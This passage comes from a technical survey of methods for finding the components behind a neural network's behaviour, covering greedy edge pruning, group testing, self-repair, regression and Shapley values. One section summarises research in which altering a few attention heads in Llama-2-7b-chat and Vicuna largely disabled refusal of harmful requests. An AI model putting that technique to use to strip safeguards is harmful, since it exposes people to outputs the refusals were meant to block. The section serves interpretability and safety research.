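3. Take the first component on the list and one of the edges into it. Replace what that edge carries with the stored value, leaving all earlier removals in place.
4. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's output distribution and the current one. If it has risen by less than θ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
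5. Test the other edges into that component in the same way, then move to the next component, until the list is finished.

Suppose θ is 0.05 and the removals so far have brought the divergence to 0.12. If removing the next edge raises it to 0.14, the search discards that edge and 0.14 becomes the new reference. If removing the edge after that would raise the divergence to 0.30, the search keeps it. Working back from the output saves runs, because a component that has lost all its outgoing edges can't affect the output, so the search can discard its incoming edges without testing them.

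The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. A thousand removals that each add 0.01 would all pass, and together they would add 10. The investigator therefore has to measure the divergence of the finished circuit separately.

One test of ACDC on GPT-2 small used sentences that give the year a war began and the first two digits of the year it ended. The model should complete the end year so that it is later than the start year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On the name-completion task, ACDC kept only heads that Wang and colleagues had also found, but unless the threshold was very small, it missed the heads that make the right answer less likely.

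These successes depended on the settings. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC's edges with those of the manual circuits over a range of thresholds. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where 1 means ACDC perfectly separates the manual circuit's edges from the rest and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Divergence, corrupted values | Divergence, zeros | Task-specific score, corrupted values |
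| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.461 |
| Name completion | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.589 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.972 |

With its standard settings (the first column of figures), ACDC did slightly better than a trained mask on all three tasks. On two of the tasks, changing the score or replacement value lowered its performance to near chance. The paper acknowledges that the manual circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the people who drew them up probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones.

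Later research still treated circuits as sets of edges but tried to avoid a separate run for every edge. Syed and colleagues replaced those runs with linear estimates from attribution patching. Avoiding separate runs matters more in larger models, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. LLaMA-3.1-8B has more than 500,000 connections between attention heads alone.

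The original style of search is still practical in small networks. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained three ten-layer transformers to convert a number to another base and report a chosen digit of the result. They used a greedy search, starting at the output, to choose which attention routes between token positions to keep. The resulting circuits kept about 20% of the candidate routes and answered 93.4% of held-out questions correctly, compared with 99.8% for the full networks. When they ignored which layer a route was in, they found 18 distinct connections across the three circuits, 17 of which were in all three.

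Darade and Thorat also repeated the search with other thresholds and got an average overlap of 93% with the shared circuit. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the circuit is an accident of one network or one threshold. It doesn't show that a search in another order would have found the same routes, and they don't claim that the circuit is unique or minimal.

### A greedy search for refusal heads

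Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, used a sweep and forward selection to study refusal. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two chat models with 1,024 heads each, on harmful requests from the public test sets AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct.

The main intervention makes a head attend equally to the current position and every earlier one, so that it outputs the unweighted average of their value vectors. This average still depends on the prompt, so the intervention is not strictly an ablation. A second intervention shrinks the head's output almost to zero, which is nearly the same as zero ablation.

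Zhou and colleagues score each head by how much the intervention changes the model's internal response to harmful prompts, which avoids generating text for every mask. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, has two versions. The version for a single prompt is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions of the intact and altered models. An aligned model nearly always begins a refusal on harmful prompts, so they treat any large change as a likely move away from refusal.

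The version for a whole set of prompts compares activations. Zhou and colleagues record the final layer's residual stream for every harmful prompt and stack the results into a matrix, with one row per prompt. A singular value decomposition then gives the main patterns of variation across the prompts. They do this for the intact model and for the altered one, keep the first few patterns of each, and measure the angles between the two groups of patterns:

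Ships = Σ arccos(σᵣ).

Here σᵣ is the cosine of the r-th angle, so a head that changes nothing scores zero. With two patterns and cosines of 0.95 and 0.80, the angles are 18° and 37°, which add up to a score of 55°.

Sahara searches for groups of heads by forward selection, using this second score instead of the refusal rate. In each round, it tries every head together with the group chosen so far and adds the one that gives the highest Ships. Zhou and colleagues usually stopped at five heads or fewer. They report that their method takes 6 hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 850 hours for scoring heads by full replies of up to 128 tokens.

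The outcome measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Altering the single highest-scoring head for each prompt raised the average rate from 0.04 to 0.64 for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 for Vicuna. The next table shows the increase for Llama-2-7b-chat when Sahara chose one group of heads for a whole set of prompts.

| Heads altered | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
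| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.63 | +0.58 |
| 2 | +0.68 | +0.65 |
| 3 | +0.72 | +0.68 |
| 4 | +0.70 | +0.62 |
| 5 | +0.66 | +0.63 |

Most of the effect comes from the first head, which a sweep would also have found. Zhou and colleagues also measured the success rate directly when altering each of the 1,024 heads on its own. Most heads made almost no difference, and the few that did were the same on both sets of prompts. This is good evidence that the effect depends on particular heads, since altering an arbitrary one does not reproduce it.

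The decline after three heads shows a risk of using an indirect score to guide the search. Ships measures how far the model's response has moved, and it keeps rising if the model starts to break down. Zhou and colleagues found that larger groups of heads led to nonsensical replies, which they counted as failed attacks. An investigator who uses such a score should therefore check the model's actual replies after every round.

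Taking the top few heads from separate rankings worked less well. When Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads for each prompt, altering the top one raised the success rate on MaliciousInstruct by 0.66, but altering the top two raised it by only 0.28. The comparison with Sahara isn't exact, because the two experiments used different versions of Ships, but the drop from 0.66 to 0.28 shows that the effect of altering two heads together can be far from the sum of their separate effects.

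The type of intervention mattered even more. When head outputs were shrunk almost to zero, groups of heads chosen for a whole set of prompts raised the success rate by at most 0.03, and the ten highest-scoring heads overlapped little with those found using equal attention. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads pick out the harmful content of a prompt, and that equal attention prevents this. They add that redundancy in the model may make some heads look unimportant.

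Alternatively, the averaged output may give later layers misleading information, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. In that case, the model might still refuse without the head. Zeroing the same heads that the equal-attention search found would help separate the two explanations. When the heads were specific to each prompt, shrinking the outputs of four heads did raise the success rate on JailbreakBench by 0.45.

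Zhou and colleagues measured success rates by phrase matching, using a list they extended after reading replies from altered models. They also counted very short or repetitive replies as failed attacks. The rise from 0.04 to 0.64 is probably too large for changes in wording to explain, but its exact size is uncertain without a judge model. Scores on five standard question-answering and reasoning tests fell only a little, which suggests that the model had not simply broken.

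Zhou and colleagues found that the highest-scoring heads in the two models overlapped considerably, whichever intervention they used. Both models were trained from Llama-2-7b, so the researchers suggest that these heads form largely before safety training. In support, they gave an aligned model the attention parameters of its base model and found that it stayed nearly as safe as before. Because the two models share a base model, they are not independent evidence about models in general, which makes later refusal studies on other model families important.

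### Choices that cannot be undone

A greedy search never reverses a choice, even when later choices have made it a bad one. The ACDC experiments showed signs of this problem. In one case, the result changed with the order in which the algorithm visited the edges into a component. In another, an early version used the logit difference as its score, and the partial circuits within a single run had values from 1.5 to 5.0. Whether an edge looked dispensable could therefore depend on when the algorithm tested it.

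van Breda and Acar measured the cost of such early choices with iterative patching, a greedy method that goes through the model layer by layer and discards each component whose loss does little harm. It alternates between backward and forward passes until nothing more can go. They compared its circuits with those from an evolutionary search, which changes many components at once. Iterative patching returned the larger circuit in 22 of 24 comparisons, with an average of 83 components against 66.

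They also report that the greedy circuits generalise less well, but the evidence for this is weaker. It consists of two greedy circuits that failed on new equations while their evolved counterparts passed. For one of these, the sine circuit, the pass mark was a logit score of 0.60, and the greedy circuit scored 0.59 while the evolved one scored 0.60.

The evolutionary search also scored more masks than the greedy search. It scored 10,000 per circuit, enough for about 80 greedy passes over the same components. Repeating the greedy search in many different orders might have closed some of the gap in results.

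A hypothetical network with three components, A, B and C, shows how a search can get stuck. Its task is to close an open bracket, which either A alone or B and C together can do.

| Ablated | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.96 |
| A | 0.95 |
| B | 0.93 |
| C | 0.92 |
| A and B | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.04 |
| B and C | 0.91 |
| All three | 0.03 |

If a sufficient set may lose at most 10% of the intact score, it must score at least 0.864. Backward elimination discards A first because that leaves the highest score. Discarding B next would lower the score to 0.05, and discarding C would lower it to 0.04, so the search stops and returns {B, C}. The smallest sufficient set is {A}, which scores 0.91, but the search never evaluates that mask. {B, C} is a local optimum because no further single removal is acceptable, and reaching {A} would require restoring A. One-pass elimination also returns {B,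 C} if it visits A first, but the four orders that start with B or C all end at {A}.

Forward selection can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose in another network the score is 0.70 with A ablated, 0.93 with either B or C ablated alone, 0.68 with A and one of the others ablated, and 0.05 with B and C ablated. The search picks A first. With a limit of two components, it returns A and one of the others at 0.68, although ablating B and C would have destroyed the behaviour. Without the limit, it ablates and reports all three, although A is unnecessary.

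Some of these errors take little computation to repair. After forward selection, the investigator can restore each selected component in turn and drop it from the set if the behaviour stays absent. This takes k masks and would remove A from the set of three. Trying every exchange of a selected component for an unselected one takes 10,140 masks for a set of 10 heads out of 1,024, about as many as the search itself. For one-pass elimination, the investigator can repeat the search in several random orders. Each repeat takes 1,024 masks, and comparing the results shows how much the answer depends on the order.

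Exchanges would correct the search that stopped at A and B, because replacing A with C gives the right pair, B and C. They don't help if the set contains neither member of an either-or pair, because a single exchange can add only one of the two.

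## Testing components in groups, and the effect of backup components

A sweep takes one mask for every head, even if only a few matter. Group testing needs far fewer masks because it ablates many heads at once. If the refusal rate stays the same, the investigator discards the group after one mask. If the rate falls, they split the group in half, test each half, and keep splitting until only single heads remain.

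### The cost of a group search

If 8 of 1,024 heads matter, there is one for every 128 heads. Narrowing 128 heads down to one takes seven halvings, so finding all eight should take about 8 × 7 = 56 tests, compared with 1,024 for testing each head separately. In general, the ideal number of tests for finding k important components among n is about k log₂(n/k).

There are about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 heads from 1,024. A test with two possible results can at best halve the number of candidates, so no procedure can guarantee finding the right eight in fewer than 65 tests. Testing both halves at every split takes 126 tests if the eight heads are evenly spread through the numbering, and 28 if they fill a single block of eight. Even 126 tests is about an eighth of the 1,024 needed to test every head individually.

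A language model with 512 heads ablated may not produce coherent text, and then a low refusal rate is not evidence about refusal. Starting with smaller groups is safer and need not take more tests. With 32 groups of 32 heads, the first round takes 32 tests, and splitting up to eight of those groups down to single heads takes up to 80 more, for a total of at most 112.

These counts assume that ablating more components never restores the behaviour (monotonicity). Otherwise, a group could contain an important head and still show no effect, because ablating another member cancels the damage. The counts also assume that ablating any group containing an important component has an effect when everything outside the group is intact. If that is false, the investigator may discard a component whose importance appears only when its backup is ablated too.

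### OR, AND and additive combinations

Chen and colleagues add a third kind of gate to the OR and AND gates described earlier. In this additive gate, which they call an ADDER, each component contributes its own share of the effect. The table shows the strength of a behaviour that depends on two components, where 1 is full strength. The equal shares in the additive column are only an example.

| Ablated | OR | AND | Additive |
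| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Components that single ablations find | none | both | both |

Group testing handles AND gates well, because ablating any group that contains A or B produces the full effect. With an OR gate, ablating a group has an effect only if the group contains both A and B. The search therefore loses the effect when a split separates them, and never detects them if they start in different groups.

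If ablating a group has an effect but ablating either half alone does not, this is therefore a sign of redundancy. Investigators often miss it because, when the first half shows no effect, they assume the effect comes from the second half and split that half without testing it. With an OR gate, no test shows an effect once a split has separated A and B, so the search keeps moving to the second part until it reaches the last head in the group. It then reports that head as solely responsible, even if it is neither A nor B.

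A group search can miss the components of an additive gate when each contributes only a small share of the effect. Suppose ablating any one of 20 heads lowers the refusal rate by 0.04, and the investigator counts only drops of at least 0.10. Ablating five of the heads together lowers the rate by 0.20, so the search keeps that group. Ablating two lowers it by only 0.08, so the search eventually discards all five heads as it splits the group further. The investigator can instead stop splitting and report the group of five as one unit.

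Chen and colleagues looked for all three gates in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They ran one search that corrupted edges in a normal run and another that restored edges in a corrupted run. They labelled an edge AND if only the corrupting search kept it, OR if only the restoring search kept it, and additive if both did. Then they removed one or two edges into the same component and measured the change in the output distribution. Removing one OR edge had little effect, removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one, and removing two additive edges had a much larger effect than removing one.

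The weak effect of single OR edges is partly a result of how they were labelled, since the corrupting search had already passed over them. Unless the two searches keep similar numbers of edges, some additive edges also end up labelled as AND or OR. A comparison with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand is more informative. The edges into an OR gate came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while those into an AND gate typically came from components with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates connect backup paths for the same function.

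### Self-repair

In the OR gate above, both components perform the function in the intact model. A transformer can also compensate for damage through self-repair, in which a later component changes its output because an earlier one is missing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of self-repair after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

McGrath and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion parameters on prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct measure converts the layer's own output into a contribution to the score of the model's top answer. The ablation measure replaces the layer's output with values from other prompts and records how far that score falls. For most prompts and layers, they found that the ablation effect was smaller than the direct contribution.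 It should have been at least as large, since ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

To find out why, they measured every layer's direct contribution again after ablating one attention layer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLP layers, which lower the top answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. These changes only partly compensated for the ablated layer. The developers had trained this model without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with losses, so dropout did not cause the compensation.

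Later research has found several mechanisms for self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews them and cites a systematic study by Rushing and Nanda, who concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have one cause. It also points out that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers because they used the direct measure, which becomes less reliable further from the output. Early layers may contain backups that these studies missed.

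The amount of repair also depends on how much the investigator ablates. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from the small model Pythia-410M, one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and copy suppression, in which certain heads push down a token that the model is about to predict, fell almost to zero. Removing a given head therefore has a different effect in a group of two than in a group of ten, and a threshold that suits large groups may not suit small ones.

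Backup heads and OR gates hide important components, but they don't by themselves break monotonicity, because ablating more of them never restores the behaviour. Components that work against the behaviour can break monotonicity. Suppose ablating head A lowers the refusal rate from 0.94 to 0.40, and also ablating head C, which normally reduces refusal, raises it to 0.90. Ablating both heads lowers the rate by only 0.04, so a search with a threshold of 0.10 discards A along with C.

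### How often the order fails in practice

Oskin (2026, *Through the Looking Glass*) measured how often monotonicity fails in language models. He ranked components, which are single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads, by how much each one directly raises the score of the model's predicted token. For each prediction, he looked for the smallest k such that zeroing the top k components at that position changes the predicted token.

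Bisection is the fast way to find the smallest k that changes the prediction. It tests a value in the middle of the range, then continues in the lower half if the prediction changed and in the upper half if it did not. This works only if every larger k also changes the prediction. Oskin checked this condition by testing every value of k in four models. The percentages in the table are shares of the predictions that changed for at least one k.

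| Model | Predictions that changed | Order failed | Bisection missed the smallest k | Largest error in k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oskin's own GPT-2-sized model | 25 | 28% | 16% | 4 |
| The same design with a sigmoid activation | 37 | 11% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-2 | 31 | 16% | 6% | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29 | 17% | 10% | 25 |

The order failed when zeroing more components restored a prediction that zeroing fewer had changed. The samples are small, and the percentages together represent 21 of 122 predictions. Bisection often happened to skip the values where the order failed, so it gave a wrong answer for only 9 of the 122, always too high. Errors this rare hardly affect a median, so a table of medians can look correct even when some individual results are wrong.

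Oskin attributes the failures to lower-ranked components taking input from some of the top-ranked ones. Removing the top k therefore changes what the rest compute before the next component is removed. Self-repair was also large in these experiments. In his own model, the predicted token's score fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the removed contributions.

He tried k = 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of bisecting, and stopped at the first value that changed the prediction. This took a median of 13 tests in his own model, while bisecting a list of about 50 takes about six. The scan finds the smallest k for this ranking, but a smaller set that skips some of the top components may exist.

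The 11% to 28% figure doesn't carry over directly to refusal. Oskin tested single next-token predictions, each of which either changes or doesn't. A refusal rate averages over many prompts, so reversals on a few of them may have little effect on it. But Oskin's result still means that investigators can't assume monotonicity, even when they add components in order of importance.

The order also failed in the search for sufficient sets. Oskin kept progressively larger parts of a traced circuit in Llama-3.2-1B and zeroed the other components. With 154, 282, 588 and 1,724 components kept, the model made its original prediction in 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of cases. He attributes this to the unusual state of a model with nearly everything ablated. Enlarging a set until it works is therefore not a safe way to show that it is sufficient.

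### A group search on a simulated nervous system

In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) used adaptive splitting to look for small sets of neurons sufficient for a task in simulated fly nervous systems. The simulations were built from connectomes, which are maps of the connections between neurons. The method tries removing a large group of neurons. If the simulation can still perform the task, the method discards the group. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries the parts.

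The researchers' main test was a walking simulator with 4,604 neurons. They always kept 145 input and motor neurons and searched the other 4,459. Earlier work had found that three of these were enough. The search reached a set of that size in five of seven runs, using 66 to 97 tests, while the ideal formula gives about 32. Testing each neuron individually once would have taken 4,459 tests. The other two runs stopped with 319 and 4,046 neurons, despite using less than half of their budget of 400 tests.

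Three of the five successful runs found the published set. The other two replaced one of its neurons with a partial substitute, and the resulting set failed a stricter check on new simulation settings.

Mahdavi and colleagues say that their test is not monotone, so the ideal of about k log n tests is not guaranteed here. One of their reasons is that removing two neurons can destroy the task even when removing either one alone does not. This is an OR gate, and it violates an assumption other than monotonicity, which is that any group whose removal destroys the task contains a neuron that is necessary by itself.

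A second version of the method tests the parts of a failed group in parallel. Two parts may each be safe to remove but not both together, so this version tests the union of the safe parts before discarding them. If the union fails, it goes back to removing the parts one at a time. In 40 runs on artificial systems of 12 components, 14 of 75 unions failed. No unions failed in additive systems or AND gates, but 73% failed in systems with a redundant pair, so a failed union is useful evidence of redundancy.

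The parallel version was also less reliable, reaching the published size in only one of four runs on the walking simulator. Another parallel version did poorly on a model of the whole fly nervous system, where it had 157,670 neurons to search. The only set it found that met the strictest limit was the complete network. That search was limited to 250 tests, so a longer one might have done better. All these results come from simulated neurons, so they are evidence about the search method rather than about transformers.

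### Repairs for a group search

Retesting unions also works in a search for a necessary set, where two discarded groups may each contain half of the same OR gate. With 1,024 heads in 32 groups, ablating each of the 496 pairs of groups once covers every pair of heads. Testing each pair of heads separately would take 523,776 masks.

If ablating two groups has an effect only when both are ablated, the investigator can keep one ablated and repeatedly halve the other until a single head remains, which takes five tests. With that head ablated, the investigator can find its partner in the first group with five more tests. Larger groups would leave fewer pairs to test, but each mask would do more general damage to the model. The search can still miss a pair if other heads ablated with it have the opposite effect, so it is worth repeating with the heads shuffled into new groups.

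The investigator can then prune the result in the same way as after forward selection, by restoring components one at a time to find any that entered the set by accident. With eight heads this takes eight masks per round, and the rounds repeat until no more heads can be restored. Larger sets need a faster version. When Oskin reduced his sufficient sets, he scored the removal of every member, then discarded the largest group of the members whose removal had the least effect that the set could lose at once. He repeated this until no single member could be removed, which makes the result locally minimal.

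Tests of pairs show how the components in a set combine. With eᵢⱼ as the mask that ablates both i and j, the excess drop is

Iᵢⱼ = R(eᵢ) + R(eⱼ) − R(0) − R(eᵢⱼ).

The interaction between two components is the drop from ablating both minus the sum of their separate drops. It is positive for an OR gate, negative for an AND gate and near zero when the effects are additive. In the two invented bracket-closing networks from earlier, it is 0.95 + 0.94 − 0.96 − 0.03 = 0.90 for the OR gate and −0.90 for the AND gate. Eight heads form only 28 pairs, so testing them all is practical.

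Testing random pairs from the whole network is mostly wasted effort. In the walking simulator, 24 random pairs all had excess damage of exactly zero, while a pair made up of two of the three important neurons had excess damage of −0.89. That value is consistent with the two neurons forming a chain, but Mahdavi and colleagues could not tell whether they do.

Backups outside the set need a different test. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, first ablate the set S that a search has already found, then rank every other component by how much its own effect has grown:

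growthⱼ = [R(m_S) − R(m_S + eⱼ)] − [R(0) − R(eⱼ)],

where m_S is the mask that ablates S. If S contains only A from the OR network, ablating B lowers the score by 0.02 before A is gone and by 0.92 afterwards, a growth of 0.90.

On the name-completion task, adding the heads found in this way to an incomplete circuit lowered a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. About half remained, so the method did not account for everything the circuit lacked. Holding the added heads fixed after ablating the primary ones sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, which is good evidence that the added heads had been compensating. Gong and colleagues' additions also did better than matched random ones in all eight of the other models they tested.

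Scoring growth for all 1,016 heads outside a set S of eight takes two masks per head, or one if a sweep has already measured each head's separate effect. Either way, this is many more masks than the group search needed. If some of the behaviour remains when S is ablated, a second group search over the remaining heads, with S ablated throughout, takes fewer masks.

Pair tests still miss three components that can each perform the same function alone, since ablating any two leaves the third. If S contains one of them, a search for pairs with S ablated can find the other two. If S contains none of them, the investigator will find them only by ablating all three together, either by chance or by testing larger groups.

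## Random masks, regression and Shapley values

A group search chooses each mask based on earlier results, so one misleading test can lead it to the wrong heads. The alternative is to draw many masks at random, score them all, and fit a model that predicts the score from the mask. Each component then appears in many masks, alongside different components each time, so no single test determines whether it remains a candidate.

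### Fitting a linear model to the scores

The simplest model of the score is linear:

R(m) ≈ b − Σ wᵢmᵢ.

Here b is the predicted score of the intact model, and wᵢ is the predicted drop from ablating component i. Least-squares regression finds the b and wᵢ that minimise the sum of squared errors over all scored masks.

The table gives invented scores for eight masks over five components, A to E, in a network that closes brackets.

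| Ablated | Score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 |
| A, D, E | 0.56 |
| B, D | 0.93 |
| C, E | 0.74 |
| A, B, E | 0.50 |
| A, C, D | 0.33 |
| B, C, D, E | 0.72 |
| A, B, C | 0.35 |

The four masks that ablate A have an average score of 0.435, and the other four average 0.835, so A's weight is 0.40. The same subtraction gives 0.02 for B, 0.20 for C, 0.00 for D and 0.01 for E, and b is 0.95. Subtracting averages works here because the masks are balanced, with each component ablated in four masks and each pair in two. Random masks are only roughly balanced, and the regression corrects for the imbalance.

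The fitted model predicts every score in the table to within 0.02. It also predicts scores for masks that nobody has run, such as 0.35 for ablating only A and C. If the effects are additive, the regression estimates them more precisely than a sweep would. A sweep would estimate A's effect from two scores, while the regression uses all eight, which cuts the variance to a quarter.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed this approach into a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR draws random masks that all ablate the same fraction of the components, scores each mask with a forward pass, and fits the linear model separately for every input. They tested it mainly on image classifiers. The score was the classifier's margin (its raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other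 class). They ablated a component by setting its weights to zero.

| Network | Components | Share ablated | Masks | Masks per component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 | 2.4 |

At the same ratios, 1,024 attention heads would need about 2,500 to 22,000 masks. An investigator can run the same masks on every prompt, so fitting a separate model for each prompt takes no extra masks.

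To test the fitted models, Shah and colleagues drew new random masks and correlated the predicted scores with the real ones. On the ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated, the average correlation was 0.65. The best of four baselines, which added up the separate effects from the sweep, reached 0.34. The other three used gradients. One approximated the sweep, and two adapted a method for measuring the importance of input features.

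The regression probably does better than the sweep because it measures each filter's effect with other filters ablated, as they are in the test masks. The number of masks doesn't explain the gap. The regression used more than four times as many as the sweep's 22,720, but Shah and colleagues report that COAR still beat the baselines with two to five times fewer masks, or 20,000 to 50,000 for the ResNet-50.

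A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variance in the scores unexplained. Accuracy also falls a little when the test masks ablate more than the masks used for fitting. On the ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated, 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. Shah and colleagues say the method also gives predictive weights for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

COAR ablates the same number of components in every mask, so adding a constant to all the weights and adjusting b to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine the ranking of the components but not the size of each effect. Deciding independently for each component whether to ablate it solves this problem, because the number ablated then varies from mask to mask.

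Predicting random masks is not the same as finding a good one, since the mask a search returns is unusual by design. Shah and colleagues tested this too. They took the weights for a set of target images T and a set of reference images Q, and ranked the components by

tᵢ = (mean of wᵢ over T − mean of wᵢ over Q) / √(sᵢ²(T)/|T| + sᵢ²(Q)/|Q|),

where sᵢ² is the variance of the weight across the images in a set. A component ranks high if ablating it hurts the targets consistently more than the reference images. With pictures of chain-link fences as targets, ablating the top eight of 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy intact. A plain ranking by effect on the targets could have picked filters that every class depends on, which is how a search for refusal components ends up breaking the model.

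Bonsai, a method that Dery and colleagues introduced in 2024 for shrinking language models, similarly scores random sub-models using only forward passes, estimates each part's importance by regression, and deletes the least important parts. It aims to keep the model's general ability with fewer parts, so it is closer to a search for a sufficient set than for a necessary one.

### The Shapley value

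A regression at a fixed ablation rate measures a component's effect with roughly the same number of others missing each time. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every possible number. Imagine ablating all n components one by one in a random order. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average drop in the score at the moment component i is ablated, over all n! orders. As a sum over the sets T that could already be ablated at that moment, it is

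φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [R(m_T) − R(m_T + eᵢ)] / C(n − 1, |T|),

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of sets of that size that don't contain i.

Suppose a network closes brackets using component C together with either A or B. It scores 0.92 if C and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0.02 otherwise. The table shows the drop in score at each step for all six orders of ablating the components.

| Order of ablation | Drop at A | Drop at B | Drop at C |
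| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B, A, C | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Effect of ablating it alone | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

A sweep shows no effect for A or B. Their Shapley values are above zero because in some orders one of them is ablated after its backup.

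Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the Shapley value to the filters of image classifiers. They chose it because it is the only way to divide the total effect among the components that meets three conditions. A component that never changes the score gets zero, two interchangeable components get the same value, and a component's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each. The third condition implies that a component's Shapley value for the average score over prompts is the average of its values for the individual prompts.

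None of these properties implies that a component with a high value is necessary. In a second network, where the three effects add up, with drops of 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.60 for C, the Shapley values are the same as before. With a threshold of 0.10, the smallest necessary set is {C} in the first network but all three components in the second, because ablating C alone there leaves a score of 0.32.

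Averaging can also cancel real effects. Ghorbani and Zou mention two neurons that help if both are present or both are absent, and do harm if just one is present. Suppose the score is 1 in the first two cases and 0 in the third. Ablating either neuron from the intact network lowers the score by 1, and then ablating the other raises it by 1. Each neuron is ablated first in half the orders, so both have a Shapley value of zero, even though losing either one alone destroys the behaviour.

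### Estimating Shapley values from samples

There are far too many orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling. Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a random order and ablate the components one by one, recording the drop at each step.
2. Once the score falls below a set floor, treat the network as dead and count all the remaining drops as zero.
3. Update each component's average drop and a confidence interval around it.
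4. Keep sampling only the components whose interval contains the k-th largest average, and stop when there are none.

Truncation, which stops an order early, reduced the number of runs by nearly a factor of ten. Step 4 treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing which of many uncertain options to sample next. The investigator wants to know which k components matter most and doesn't need exact values for the rest, so the samples should go to components near the boundary between the top k and the others. On a face classifier with 2,976 filters, plain sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit version took fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988.

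The main experiment used Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. Accuracy fell from 74% to 38% when the ten filters with the highest Shapley values were fixed at their mean outputs, and to 8% when the top 20 were fixed. Fixing 20 random filters made no difference. This shows that the ranking finds filters the network needs. But general accuracy is the easiest behaviour to destroy, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can isolate one behaviour from the others.

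Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, adapted the method to find attention heads that reduce accuracy in XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned only on English data. They measured accuracy on 512 examples in the language under study. They ended each order when fewer than half the heads remained, which avoids choosing a floor for every data set. As a result, the estimates describe the heads' effects in a mostly intact model and are no longer true Shapley values.

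To decide when a head needs no more sampling, Held and Yang use the empirical Bernstein inequality. After t samples with average μ̂ and standard deviation σ, the true average μ satisfies

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ σ√(2 ln(3/δ)/t) + 3R ln(3/δ)/t

with probability at least 1 − δ. In this formula, R is the range of values a sample can take, not the refusal score. They set R to 1 and δ to 0.1. Since they wanted only the harmful heads, they stopped sampling a head as soon as its lower bound rose above zero. At the end, they removed every head whose upper bound was below zero. Three separate runs removed the same heads.

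Held and Yang tested how well a model could tell whether one sentence follows from another after they removed between four and nine heads per language. Accuracy rose in all fifteen languages, though not all the gains were statistically significant. In Chinese, it rose from 73.5% to 77.2%. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy in almost every language. These gains are good evidence that some heads reduce a model's accuracy on a task.

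*Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (Fekete and Bjerva, 2024) used the same estimator to find the heads that two smaller language models depend on for particular grammatical constructions. It changed the stopping rule so that sampling ends for a head once its interval lies entirely above or below zero. Ablating the ten heads with the highest values, about 7% of the total, had a large effect on accuracy for many of the constructions.

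The stopping rule determines how samples are divided among the heads. Under Fekete and Bjerva's rule, sampling almost never stops for a head whose true effect is zero, and most heads have effects close to zero. The rule Held and Yang used has the same problem and also keeps sampling the harmful heads. Comparing each head's interval with the k-th largest average takes fewer samples to find the heads that a behaviour depends on most, because it drops unimportant heads early.

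The Bernstein bound is conservative. Suppose a head's average drop is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the interval excludes zero only after about 1,200 samples, nearly all of them needed because of the term that contains R. If no single head can change the score by more than 0.05 in either direction, R can be 0.1 and about 170 samples are enough. If nothing limits the changes, R should be 2 rather than 1, since a drop in accuracy can lie between −1 and 1.

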